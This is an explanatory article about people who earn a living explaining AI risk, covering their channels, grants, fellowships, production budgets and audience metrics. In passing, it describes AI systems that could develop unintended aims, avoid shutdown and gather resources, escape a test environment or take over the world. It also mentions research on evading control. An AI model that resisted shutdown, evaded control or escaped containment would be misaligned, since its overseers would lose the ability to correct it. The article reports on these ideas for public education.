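# Earning a living as an independent explainer of AI risk

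## Who explains AI risk for a living

Independent explainers of AI risk earn all or part of their living by telling the public about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. They publish videos, podcasts, newsletters and books under their own name or channel, and are not on the staff of a newsroom, an AI laboratory or a campaign. AI risk means the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction, although some creators also use the phrase for nearer harms such as job loss. The occupation barely existed ten years ago, but by 2026 it had its own funders and training programmes.

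### The claim and the dispute over it

These creators explain the claim that companies may build AI systems more capable than people and then lose control of them. Engineers train such systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and training can leave a system with aims that differ from the ones its makers intended, which researchers call inner misalignment. On this view, greater intelligence would not correct those aims, because a very capable system can pursue almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis). Almost any goal also gives a system reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources (instrumental convergence). Soroush Pour, who interviewed the YouTube educator Robert Miles for a podcast in November 2023, singled out these three ideas as ones Miles covers in more depth than most introductions do.

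Experts disagree about how likely any of this is, and how soon. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that those who develop the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) presented his thread alongside warnings from other researchers at the leading laboratories. Two months earlier, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international means of slowing development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This is good evidence of worry inside the industry but weaker evidence about extinction, since a person can want a slower pace for many reasons.

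On the other side, *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, said that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. In their view, the forecasts overrate existing technology and underrate the complexity of the real world. The report cited no survey to support "most", and it came out before the petition and the resignations made news that summer. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) accepted that AI already does harm and carries many real risks, but argued that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made matters worse.

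### Kinds of work

Explainer video is the oldest and still the best-known form of the trade. Rob Miles speaks to the camera from a script that he writes and edits closely. He told Liron Shapira, in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, that unscripted interviews make him nervous because he lacks that control. He holds that simplifying an idea never requires saying anything false. He also narrates Rational Animations, a channel that turns arguments about AI and rationality into animated films. Siliconversations also makes AI safety animations. Drew Spartz's channel Species began by covering developments in the AI industry and has moved towards narrative, including stories of how a superhuman AI might take over the world.

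Interview and debate shows need less scripting and run longer. Shapira hosts Doom Debates, where he asks guests for their "P(Doom)", the probability they assign to an AI catastrophe, and then argues with them. When Miles came on, they disagreed about whether people worried about safety should work at AI companies. Miles thought some should, to influence the companies from within, while Shapira thought this lent respectability to a reckless enterprise. Doom Debates' *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk* describes the show's openly persuasive purpose of making it common knowledge that experts and famous people treat superintelligence as an urgent danger. Nathan Labenz hosts The Cognitive Revolution, which is closer to a trade podcast about AI. He suggested to Marcus Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, that he gets more engagement from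 audio-only listeners than from his YouTube audience.

Short video draws in people with little previous interest in the subject. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, covers AI mainly through work and jobs, for an audience that is about 70% women. In July 2026 nearly 60 creators, many of them beginners, moved into a converted hotel in Berkeley for a month-long camp called Plz Don't Kill Us. Lodging was free, but fellows had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, and anyone who missed the midnight deadline would be evicted, according to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations concerned with human extinction from AI, paid part of the cost. The organisers told the fellows they didn't have to post about AI. They hoped people with their own followings in fashion or comedy would come to the subject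 by themselves. A few did, including Avalon Warren, who had posted mostly about hair, makeup and fashion before making a video about a security breach involving OpenAI.

Zvi Mowshowitz is the central figure in newsletters. He writes very long roundups of AI news on Substack, quoting others and answering them point by point. The sceptics have independent explainers too, such as Marcus, who also publishes on Substack. Books are the slowest form, but the most likely to be discussed on other people's shows. The best-known recent example, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at MIRI and so do not depend on book sales as an independent author would.

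Some explainers work in languages other than English. In French, Gaëtan Selle runs The Flares and Shaïman Thürler runs Le Futurologue, while Lê Nguyên Hoang's Science4All and Thibaut Giraud's Monsieur Phi cover AI risk among other topics in science and philosophy. Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation now called Coefficient Giving, contracted with Selle for French videos about longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. One fellow at the Berkeley camp was a 19-year-old law student from Chile who makes science videos in Spanish.

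### How explaining became an occupation

As an undergraduate at the University of Nottingham, Miles concluded that human-level AI would probably arrive in his lifetime and would not go well by default. He began a doctorate because he thought solving the problem meant becoming a researcher. Meanwhile, he appeared on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science, and found that its viewers liked hearing about AI safety. Shapira dates his change of career to 2011, when he left the doctorate, but Miles says the thought that he could do this for a living came "only very gradually", after the Computerphile videos had done well. He thinks his own channel had a thousand subscribers before it had a thousand views because Computerphile's audience followed him there, an advantage few of his successors started with.

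For some years Miles was almost the only person explaining AI risk for a living. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) list of grants includes one to him for videos on AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the aims their makers intend), alongside grants for research projects and community work. When Abramovitch later asked people whom they thought of as AI safety communicators, essentially everyone named Miles first, and a few credited his videos with their careers. One creator replied that this was due more to his early start and his appearing on screen than to any great difference in quality.

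Animation brought larger teams and made channels more dependent on foundations. Open Philanthropy gave Rational Animations two early grants to animate videos about AI risk and related topics. According to the page for a later, larger grant, the earlier support dates from November 2021. The stated purpose was to enlarge the community of people working against global catastrophes. A foundation with that aim can value a small audience of future researchers more than a large audience of casual viewers, and Miles's standing in the field suggests that the early channels did reach some future researchers.

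The growth of 2025 and 2026 was aimed at the general public. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that for about a decade, wealthy donors had paid for work meant to persuade elite institutions, and had created a career path for talented people into laboratories, universities, think tanks and government. The wider public had not been persuaded. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans now working on AI safety, found that people ranked extinction lowest among their worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. Then discontent with AI companies spread across both American parties, and safety groups saw a chance to reach the public. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic in 2022 and founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, decided that there was now plenty of research on how AI might evade control but too few people who could explain it.

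*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that imagines superhuman AI arriving within a few years, also drew people into the work and gave several channels a story to film. The founder of the Frame Fellowship, a residential programme for creators, turned down a consulting job after reading it, according to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*. In the same post, the maker of Siliconversations describes the work without such programmes as "a very lonely career, esp in the beginning".

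### Who counts as independent

An independent creator decides what to publish, whoever pays for it. This distinguishes independents from the salaried presenter and producers of a staff channel such as AI in Context, which belongs to the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, the team explains that it chose *AI 2027* for its first video as a matter of channel strategy, because a compelling story would hold viewers who did not yet know or trust the team. An independent creator may reason the same way, but bears the loss if the video fails.

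General science creators fall outside the occupation for a different reason. Hank Green's channel SciShow made an episode with money from ControlAI, a British advocacy group, but Green's income does not depend on AI risk and he does not share the group's view. He said he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Video Creation and Translation* describes a two-year contract with the animation studio Kurzgesagt for videos on topics that include humanity's long-run future, but Kurzgesagt remained a general educational channel. Creators can also take a public position on AI without earning a living from it. In autumn 2026 Kurzgesagt, the engineer and entertainer Mark Rober and other creators signed a call for a global slowdown of AI. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* puts their channels' combined subscribers at more than 300 million.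 Their stated reasons ranged from AI models escaping a test environment to misinformation and the natural environment.

Dwarkesh Patel is the hardest to classify. He hosts a popular podcast of long interviews, many of them with AI researchers and executives, and the danger of AI comes up often but isn't the show's subject. Abramovitch and Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform that funds such projects, argued for some time over whether to include Patel in their comparison of AI safety channels. Chen wanted to include him because his show reaches important people. Abramovitch thought very few of the episodes counted as AI safety. When he informally asked people to name AI safety YouTubers, nobody volunteered Patel, and when someone brought him up, people did not think of him as one.

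Chen's test is based on a show's audience, while Abramovitch's is based on its subject. An informal poll about reputation can't show which test is better, because a podcast can shape what influential people think about AI risk without being known as a show about AI risk. Abramovitch's test is more useful for the question of livelihood, because Patel could stop discussing AI risk and still have a podcast to sell, whereas Miles or Shapira would have to find other work. But under that test, any total for the occupation's audience leaves out listeners to some of the conversations that may matter most.

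Freedom to decide is also hard to observe from outside. Ronny Fernandez, who helped run the Berkeley camp, told Transformer that he would encourage fellows to make videos against taking extinction seriously if they felt that way. The magazine's reporter watched hundreds of the camp's videos and found none that did this. That could have happened without any instruction. The organisers chose the fellows, admired them and lived among them for a month, and Fernandez conceded that this gave people some incentive to agree.

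### How money and attention are counted

Creators have four main sources of income. Platforms such as YouTube sell ads around their videos and give them a share of the revenue. Audiences pay them directly through donations or subscriptions. Grantmakers, mostly foundations and funds already worried about AI, pay for work they want to exist; if a project is not a charity, a registered charity known as a fiscal sponsor may receive the grant on its behalf. Sponsors pay for a place in the work, either through commercial sponsorship, where a company pays for a mention of its product, or through a paid message, where an advocacy or industry group pays for content on AI policy or AI risk.

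An explainer can get a grant before having any audience, but earns advertising money only after people have watched. Abramovitch found that most of the channels he examined were not profitable and relied on donations. The Cognitive Revolution, which has substantial income from sponsors, was an exception. Abramovitch expected the best work to pay for itself eventually.

Creators and funders measure the audience in several ways. A watch hour is one hour of video actually played, summed over all viewers, and a creator can read the total from YouTube's own records. Outsiders usually have to estimate, and they do it in viewer-minutes:

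viewer-minutes = views × length in minutes × average percentage viewed

The last term is the share of a video that the average viewer watches before leaving. Abramovitch assumed 33% where he had no data. A creator in his comparison objected that while a good 12-minute video might average 40%, their own most viewed podcasts averaged 12%. A two-hour podcast with 10,000 views comes to 396,000 viewer-minutes at 33% but 144,000 at 12%.

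Click-through rate is the share of people who click on a video after seeing its title and thumbnail. YouTube counts a showing only if the thumbnail stays visible for more than a second. The rate can fall even as a video succeeds. YouTube's *Decoding CTR & impressions in your Analytics* gives the example of a video shown 10,000 times, mostly to loyal fans, with a rate of 9%, or about 900 clicks. A week later, it has been shown 100,000 times and the rate is 3.5%, or about 3,500 clicks. For a creator trying to reach people who have never thought about AI risk, the lower rate may be the better sign.

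Two more measures concern money, and beginners often confuse them. CPM is what an advertiser pays for a thousand showings of an advertisement. RPM is what the creator receives per thousand views, after the platform takes its share and counting views that carried no advertisement. In the worked example in YouTube's *Understand ad revenue analytics*, a video has 5,000 views, of which 1,000 carry one advertisement and 500 carry two. That makes 2,000 showings, so if the advertiser pays $7 in total, the CPM is $3.50. If the platform passed half of that $7 to the creator, the creator would receive $3.50 for 5,000 views, an RPM of 70 cents, which is a fifth of the CPM.

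RPM also includes channel memberships and some payments from viewers, but it leaves out most sponsorships, merchandise and speaking fees, as well as foundation grants. A channel can therefore have a very low RPM and still support the person who runs it.

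## What the work costs and how long it goes unpaid

Whether a channel can support anyone depends first on what its maker has to spend before taking any pay. A short clip may take only hours, while a long, polished video can need a studio, a crew and weeks of editing. A charity funds AI in Context, but its team has published a production schedule and budgets, and an independent creator has to go through much the same steps.

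### Making one long video

The channel's first video dramatised *AI 2027* and took about nine weeks to make. The second was about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the episode in which it called itself "MechaHitler". That video took about eleven weeks.

The team starts by choosing a topic from a running list of dozens of ideas, looking for a story that can help explain technical points. For the best ideas, it drafts titles, openings and arguments for and against before picking one. Choosing took one to three weeks for the Grok video and almost no time for the first video, because *AI 2027* already supplied a story.

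The outline and script take another three to four weeks, and the team calls scripting its biggest bottleneck. Colleagues, outside volunteers and technical advisers all comment on drafts. On both videos, the writers changed the text at the last minute, so the team had to reshoot scenes and record extra voice-over. Late changes can also cost money, because a reshoot may require renting a second studio.

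The main shoot lasts two or three days. The team rents a studio and hires a director of photography, a lighting chief, a sound operator and assistants. The Grok video cost more than the first, partly because crews and studios are more expensive in the San Francisco Bay Area and partly because of travel and props, some of which the team later thought unnecessary.

Animated channels pay for drawing instead. Michaël Trazzi, a former machine-learning engineer who makes films and clips about AI safety, put simple animation at about $1,000 a minute and complex work like Rational Animations' at about $10,000. At those rates, animating a ten-minute film would cost between $10,000 and $100,000. These were rough guesses he made while questioning another film-maker's budget, not prices quoted by the studio.

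Editing takes about four and a half weeks from the end of the shoot to the launch. A single round of review can bring more than 200 comments, on anything from a cut that feels too fast to whether to film a section again. Meanwhile the team prepares thumbnails and titles, which it keeps changing for days or weeks after the launch. It uses a YouTube feature that tests versions against each other, and considers this testing crucial to the first video's success. It tries to launch midweek so that staff are at work to make the changes.

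The team's typical schedule is 13 weeks per video, including a rest after each launch, or about four videos a year. The third video, on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, took longer because, according to 80,000 Hours, the project was ambitious and the team chose not to publish during the holidays. The presenter, Aric Floyd, interviewed Nate Soares for five hours. By then the channel employed its director and editor full time, had hired an operations associate and had contracted a second editor and animator. It also planned to have three people writing scripts in parallel, a way around the bottleneck that isn't open to someone working alone.

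### Two prices for the same video

The team puts the total cost at about $160,000 for the first video and $174,000 for the second. Direct costs, such as crew and studio, were about $50,000 and $64,000. The rest is the value of staff time, roughly 450 hours per video. The team assumed the second video took as many hours as the first, without asking everyone again.

Abramovitch had earlier put the cost of the first video at $126,000, using Floyd's figures of $50,750 in direct costs and about $75,200 in staff time. The direct costs match those in the later total, so nearly all of the difference comes from staff time. The later total includes about $110,000 for staff time, or $244 an hour for 450 hours. The earlier figure works out to $167 an hour if it covers the same hours. The team said its total depended on assumptions about how to count staff time, but didn't say what they were. The team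 may have used a higher rate the second time, or Floyd may have counted fewer hours.

Few independents would value their own time at either rate. A salary of $100,000 for 2,000 hours of work is $50 an hour, and at that rate the first video would have cost about $73,000, which is still a lot for one person to risk. Before the launch the team expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, and a charity can survive a result like that more easily than a creator who paid for the studio out of savings.

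### What one-person channels spend

Drew Spartz told Abramovitch that he had spent $100,000 on all the videos on Species. He thought $200,000 was a fair total if he also valued about a year of his own time at $100,000. On these figures, Species had to bring in $100,000 before Spartz had anything to live on, and $200,000 before he had earned as much as he would have in a $100,000 job.

The figure for Rob Miles is much less reliable. Abramovitch found records of about $300,000 in grants to Miles from the Long-Term Future Fund across three years. Before Miles had replied to him, he averaged that to $100,000 a year and multiplied it by roughly ten years of video-making to get $1 million. The estimate is therefore an outsider's guess based on one funder's grants, not on what Miles spent. Readers can't work out from it how much a Miles video costs or how much he has kept as pay.

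Guesses of this kind can be much too low or much too high. Rational Animations told Abramovitch that it had spent about $4.4 million, about $900,000 more than he had inferred from its known grants. A maker of short clips objected that his work had cost $8,000 so far, not the $24,000 Abramovitch had listed.

Trazzi's budgets are better evidence because he published them himself. He spent about $13,500 on contractors for a video about a hunger strike over Google DeepMind's work. Editing took about $8,000, scriptwriting about $1,500, and the thumbnail, sound mixing and voice-over $4,000. Donors covered $4,500 of the total. The $13,500 included no pay for Trazzi. A creator who made one such video a month would need about $162,000 a year before earning anything.

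His documentary about SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, went much further over budget. In Manifund's *SB-1047 Documentary Post-mortem*, Trazzi described how a project planned for six weeks and $55,000 took 27 weeks and $157,000, about $14,000 more than he had raised. He had left animation out of the original budget and underestimated what an experienced editor would cost. In November he rushed out a rough cut for a conference, with an editor and software that he didn't use again. For the next two months he could afford only one editor, who worked more slowly without an assistant. Then new money arrived, and seven people worked on the film full time. Trazzi believes that having the full team from the start would have saved about two months.

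He had planned to pay himself $15,000 for ten weeks. The work took 27 weeks and his pay stayed the same, so he earned a little over $500 a week, and his total pay was about 9% of the spending. He paid other people's invoices first. Ethan Nelson, who wanted to switch his YouTube channel from AI business to AI safety, would have divided his money similarly, with 70% of the budget in his Manifund application going to the production team.

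### Podcasts, clips and newsletters

A podcast doesn't need sets or animation, but it comes out often and needs steady production help. Doom Debates lists a producer and producer interns alongside its host, and Nathan Labenz agreed with an estimate that half of The Cognitive Revolution's spending went on production and half on his salary. If a podcaster stops paying for production, episodes stop or get worse, whereas a video-maker can cut spending almost to nothing between projects.

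Nearly all the cost of making short clips is the creator's labor. In 2025 Trazzi applied through Manifund for $2,000 a week to cut and post clips from other people's interviews. He said he spent five or six hours a day searching podcasts for good moments, and another two or three on captions, sound, framing and uploads. He cut three to five clips a day and posted only the best one to three. At seven to 21 posts a week, that comes to about $95 to $285 per posted clip.

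Several donors thought that was a lot. One hoped that somebody would take up the idea as a hobby if Trazzi had to drop it. Abramovitch doubted that the work was full time and objected to $100,000 a year, which Trazzi had justified as what he could earn as a machine-learning engineer in France. Abramovitch argued that students or people in poorer countries could get the same results for a quarter or a fifth of the money. Trazzi answered that few people understand both AI and short-form editing, and that a replacement would need months to build an audience and might well fail. Spartz agreed that the work was highly skilled, and said that a video 10% better than its competitors might get ten times the views.

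Abramovitch was asking what it would cost a donor to replace Trazzi, while Trazzi was asking what would let him keep going. Neither hired anyone to test the replacement cost. Trazzi conceded that an engineer's salary was the wrong comparison and instead offered the rate that safety nonprofits had already paid him for video work. He said he charged companies at least 30% more.

A newsletter costs even less money. It needs no crew, editor or voice-over, and a writer can start with a computer and a free account. But it still takes research and writing, which are the slowest part of the job at AI in Context.

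Beginners on YouTube can also keep their bills low. In *AI Governance YouTube Channel*, a 2024 Manifund application, Gaurav Yadav asked for $1,000 to help him try weekly explainers for a month or two. He expected to spend 10 to 15 hours researching each topic and 25 to 30 hours a week in all. He needed only editing software at about £18 a month and perhaps a £60 microphone. Trazzi, commenting as a donor, told him that a phone was generally as good as a $1,000 camera and that he would rather pay for Yadav's hours. Yadav then set aside 50 to 60% of the money for his time. He had raised $702, but even the full $1,000 would have paid him at most about $6 an hour for the first month.

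### Living without an income

A new creator also has to cover rent and food, possibly for a long time. Spartz told the donors arguing over Trazzi's clips that it normally takes years to get any meaningful traction on YouTube. When Abramovitch gathered his figures, some of the creators were living on savings and paying themselves nothing, so he had to ask them to put a value on their time.

In spring 2026, a former communications director of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, applied on Manifund for a year's salary. He had been making videos full time for about three months, living on his savings. He had already run a football channel that reached 10,000 subscribers, and several of his short videos on AI had passed a million views. In the month before he applied, he had about 372,000 views on Instagram, 23,000 on YouTube and 21,000 on TikTok. Only 6,000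 of those were for long YouTube videos, although he planned to make one or two of them every week, plus clips and sketches. He had raised nothing, and in April the listing showed no bids.

The long unpaid stretch on the documentary led Trazzi to ask for a full salary for his clips. By his count, he had paid himself for only two of the eight or nine months he spent on the film. He concluded that a creator can't treat pay as "a cherry on top" after settling everything else, because nobody can work productively for long without it. He had considered asking only for enough to cover his bills, but didn't think he could sustain that.

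There is less evidence about burnout. The maker of Siliconversations called the early years lonely and thought a programme for new creators would probably reduce burnout, which implies that he considers it a common danger. AI in Context builds rest into its schedule, and its staff draw salaries while they recover, whereas a creator living on savings loses money during a break.

But money doesn't remove the pressure to publish. Hank Green had an established audience and several projects when fans accused him in 2026 of reading a script written by AI. He said he had used ChatGPT only for research and had been "under a ton of pressure" to produce the video, according to Fortune (2026). He apologised and planned to pause his personal channel and two daily word games. The parallel is loose, because his case combined overwork with public embarrassment.

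### People who stop

Most of the figures above come from people who were still working or were asking for money to continue. Creators who give up have little reason to publish a budget, so the typical beginner has probably earned less than these figures suggest.

One of the fuller accounts of an explainer stopping work comes from a neighbouring subject, effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Jeroen Willems launched a channel about it, A Happier World, in November 2020 and made 14 long videos, which drew 1,000 to 13,000 views each, and 26 short ones. He lived partly on a grant. A week after it ended, he learned that the fund would not renew it. He was then in the middle of making a video about monitoring sewage for signs of new pandemics.

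Willems appealed to donors and raised a little over a month's salary. When the money ran out, he reported on Manifund that the video still lacked music, footage and small animations. He closed the fundraiser, began looking for a job, and said he would work on the video when he could. He released it two years after he had begun, having taken several breaks of months at a time.

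## Grants and fellowships

Willems, the maker of A Happier World, later returned to funded work. Shortly before its autumn 2026 session, the Frame Fellowship in San Francisco named him one of its 14 new fellows. He planned to make short and long videos about AI safety. Grants and fellowships can pay an explainer through the early years, but the money ends on a set date, and only a few organisations give it.

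### From application to renewal

Creators apply for grants with a proposal that describes the work, gives a budget and points to earlier videos or episodes. The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small grants to individuals, accepted proposals all year round until it closed in 2026. One of its managers would investigate a proposal, and colleagues would comment or vote on it. As Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) explain in *May 2023 to March 2024*, the fund leaned towards approving a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral. The managers thought they were more likely to find the occasional great success by following one person's enthusiasm than by seeking a consensus.

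The fund accepted 37% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023), but only 19% (159 of 825) over the next 11 months. Both figures cover research and other projects as well as communication.

Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, had a rule of thumb that pay should be 30% below what the applicant could earn in industry. He thought self-employed people should get 20 to 40% more than that, to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. Someone who could earn $100,000 in industry would get $70,000, or $84,000 to $98,000 if self-employed. Habryka wanted to avoid losing talented people to industry, but he worried that high pay with little supervision would attract grifters. By 2023 he was rethinking the rule because money had become scarce.

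Creators usually promise an amount of work, not a number of viewers. The fund paid Daniel Filan $23,544 for 12 more episodes of AXRP, his podcast of interviews with AI safety researchers. That is about $1,960 an episode, including hosting, editing and transcription. On Manifund, a maker of street interviews asked for $20,000 to make four or five videos a week in a three-month pilot, or $150,000 to work full-time for a year. The pilot comes to roughly $310 to $385 a video.

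The grants come with few conditions. In 2019 Habryka wrote that Long-Term Future Fund grantees only had to spend the money on the project they had applied for, "in some fashion", and obey any legal restrictions. Managers check more seriously when a creator asks for more money, by looking at what the last grant produced. A creator can't count on a renewal, as Willems found.

On Manifund, an applicant posts a public page with a minimum and a target amount, and donors pledge money to the project. The applicant receives the money only if pledges reach the minimum, the applicant signs a grant agreement and Manifund approves the project. Otherwise the donors get their money back. Donors can also question the applicant in public, as they did over Trazzi's clips. In late 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund pointed out that no funder has to look at any given project, and that an applicant can't explain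 private circumstances on a public page.

### What the Long-Term Future Fund paid Miles for

In March 2019 the fund gave Rob Miles $39,000. He wrote in his application that he wanted to show technically minded young people that AI safety was a real and growing field, full of hard problems. He also wanted to give researchers videos they could share instead of explaining the ideas themselves, and he hoped the work would push him to become a researcher. Habryka, who wrote up the grant, liked that Miles treated alignment as a technical problem rather than a political quarrel and didn't sacrifice accuracy for views. At the time, videos on Miles's own channel averaged about 20,000 views, while his appearances on Computerphile often passed 100,000.

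Miles had earlier asked for money to make videos with a project called RAISE. Habryka was sceptical of what RAISE was developing and thought Miles should concentrate on his own videos, but the grant left Miles free to work with RAISE if he thought that more valuable.

The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) treated its next grant, of $60,000, mostly as a renewal. Average views on Miles's channel had grown about fivefold. Habryka said it wouldn't surprise him if more than 15% of the people who first came across AI alignment in the previous year had done so through the channel, though this was a guess. His main worry, which an advertiser would have had no reason to share, was that growth might be bad for the field at that time, because it could spread bad ideas or bring in people without the background to contribute. He put at least a 5% probability on this, but trusted Miles to notice and respond.

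The fund made the largest of the three grants between May 2023 and March 2024, paying $121,575 for one year through Miles's fiscal sponsor, Ashgro. Miles's own pay was $71,000, or about 58% of the grant, compared with the 9% Trazzi kept on his SB 1047 film. The remaining $50,000 or so was for contractors and other expenses. The grant supported videos, podcast appearances, advice to researchers, an online community and a large collection of answers to common questions.

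Linchuan Zhang, who wrote up this grant, thought the videos were more valuable than the rest of that work, but counted it against Miles that he had made no new ones in the previous year. The fund paid anyway, because his earlier videos had done well for their cost and he was asking for much less than he could earn elsewhere. By the time the report came out, Miles had released a long video that partly explained the gap. A year without uploads would have done much more harm to a channel that depended on advertising income. However, this is one creator with an unusual record, and Zhang warned that the grants he chose to highlight were probably not typical.

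The three grants add up to $220,575. Abramovitch puts the total at about $300,000, so Miles probably received around $80,000 more from at least one other grant. Abramovitch's average of $100,000 a year is probably too high, because the first of these grants dates from 2019 and the last paid for a year that began in 2023 at the earliest. Over five years, $300,000 is $60,000 a year, and Miles had to pay contractors out of that.

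### How much Rational Animations received

Rational Animations needed far larger sums because it pays a studio of animators. Open Philanthropy first listed its 2024 grant to the channel as €2,740,000 (about $2,980,355) over two years, which is often rounded to $3 million. Good Ventures' *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2024)* lists the grant at €1,370,000 (about $1,495,355) and notes that the amount changed in January 2025. Good Ventures funded most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended, so the later figure is the one to use.

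In euros, the new amount is exactly half the old one. Good Ventures may have decided to pay for one year instead of two, but it gives no reason and still describes the grant as lasting two years. Over two years, the new amount comes to about $750,000 a year, which would pay for about 75 minutes of film annually at Trazzi's rough price of $10,000 a minute for this kind of animation.

The revision also makes it less clear who funded the channel as a whole. The known grants in Abramovitch's count already fell about $900,000 short of the $4.4 million the channel had spent. If he counted the 2024 grant at its original size, the known grants total only about $2 million after the revision, and other money must have covered more than half of the spending. If he used the reduced amount, the shortfall is still about $900,000.

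A person working alone can respond to a smaller grant by making fewer videos, but a studio with employees has to replace the money or let people go, so the studio depends more on a single funder's decision.

### Grants for reaching the general public

The Long-Term Future Fund paid Miles to reach future researchers, while the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that opposes the race to build superhuman AI, is trying to reach the general public. Its *Digital Media Accelerator* favours creators who already have a following, especially those willing to cover AI risk regularly. The programme's examples include a daily AI news account on TikTok, a newsletter about new safety papers, and an existing educational channel's short series on jobs. Creators have to disclose the support in a way that suits their platform.

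The institute also tells applicants which topics it prefers. In September 2026 these were the industry's "race-to-replace" people and the alternatives to it, harms and incidents caused by advanced AI, and the possibility of losing control of such systems. Someone who already wanted to cover these subjects would give up nothing by applying, but someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely would probably find it hard to get the money. These terms are still looser than payment for a specific video, since a creator can propose an entire channel or podcast, but they allow less room for disagreement than Habryka gave Miles.

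The institute also warned in September that decisions were taking longer than usual. A creator with no other income can't easily wait. The people who run EA Funds, which housed the Long-Term Future Fund, say that applicants who don't get money in time may choose a doctorate or a secure job instead.

### Fellowships as a way in

The Long-Term Future Fund was patient with Miles because of his record, and few beginners have one like it. A fellowship supports beginners for a few weeks with some mix of money, housing, advice and introductions. They leave with work to show the next funder.

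In 2025 Mox, a San Francisco workspace linked to Manifund, proposed a fellowship that would pay 20 creators for three months. The plan grew partly out of attempts to measure viewers' attention. Mox argued that each dollar spent on AI safety videos bought about 120 minutes of viewing. When Austin Chen introduced Abramovitch's comparison of channels, he said that videos were among Manifund's most popular projects and that Manifund might do more to support them, perhaps through a fellowship at Mox. He also wanted better estimates of what the money achieved. The comparison came from people who already funded such videos and were considering funding more, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat it.

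The programme that followed, Frame, was smaller and shorter. Its first cohort, which ran for eight weeks from January to March 2026, had 11 fellows chosen from more than 150 applicants. They got money, office and studio space, and advice from Miles, Spartz and others. Some had already been doing this work for years, including Gaëtan Selle, who had made French videos with funding from Open Philanthropy.

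Winning a fellowship place can still leave living costs uncertain. Vin Sixsmith won a place in the Frame fellowship after taking the grand prize in a Future of Life Institute contest with a long video about AI risk. In *AI Safety Communication FRAME Fellowship*, he asked donors on Manifund for $12,500 to cover flights from the Netherlands, lodging, food and local transport. In mid-January, less than three weeks before the start, he had raised nothing. He had also applied to Coefficient Giving, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Frame's co-founder later described its funding as "generous", so Sixsmith may have needed less than he feared, but he had to plan the move before he knew that.

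According to the Frame Fellowship, its first cohort published more than 260 pieces that drew an estimated 7 million views. Each fellow published about three pieces a week, and each piece averaged 27,000 views. Afterwards, 60% of the fellows (six or seven people) received funding, contracts or partnerships from groups including the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, the Seismic Foundation and BlueDot Impact.

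The follow-on money is the more useful result for someone trying to earn a living, but Frame published these figures while recruiting and raising money for its next cohort. It had also chosen people who seemed likely to succeed, so measuring what the fellowship added would require comparing the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. The fellows said eight weeks was too short, and the co-founder admitted that reimbursements and visa paperwork took much longer than planned. Mentors had mostly given single sessions, so Frame decided to match them with particular creators next time.

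The second cohort, of 14 fellows, was due to run for ten weeks, from 7 September to 15 November 2026. Frame introduced it about ten days before the start, so its account describes plans, not results. Several fellows already had long careers. One had reported for CNBC, another had co-founded a studio with a million subscribers, and a third had made investigative films for major outlets. People with that much experience probably need introductions to the field more than training in video.

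Six of the 14 fellows were to work with an existing organisation. One would make content for the Center for AI Safety, and another would publicise Apart Research's work. Frame had earlier offered to place fellows with safety groups to "amplify your messages". Working with an organisation may be a steadier way to earn a living than starting a channel, since the organisation can hire a fellow it likes. But spending ten weeks on an organisation's message is close to staff communications work, and fellows who do this are independent only if they still decide what to publish.

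The Berkeley residency, Plz Don't Kill Us, put more weight on the number of people than on polish. Winsome Marketing's *Grimes, AI Doom, and a Berkeley Residency* (2026) puts the residency's fundraising goal at $800,000. About 60% of that, or $480,000, had come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker backed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and other donors. These figures come from a marketing agency's blog post about a programme it did not run, so they need confirmation from the organisers. If the organisers raised the full amount and spent it on the nearly 60 people who came, the month cost about $13,000 a person, slightly more than Sixsmith wanted for two months.

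Keltan, an organiser who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Transformer that he hoped for more views per dollar than advertising would have bought. He also wanted lasting connections with creators who later became famous, so that the organisers could call on them if needed. These goals had little to do with whether fellows could stay in the trade. Fellows would have to pay their own rent after July. One fellow said many of the others meant to stay in the Bay Area, and some were discussing shared houses for creators.

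### What creators gain and what they risk

The strongest argument for grants is that they free creators from having to chase views. The fund admired Miles for not seeking the largest possible audience and paid him after a year without videos. Filan's grant is another example, because a podcast of long technical conversations with researchers has a small audience. Asya Bergal, who recommended that grant, cared that researchers explained their motives and doubts more openly in conversation than in their papers.

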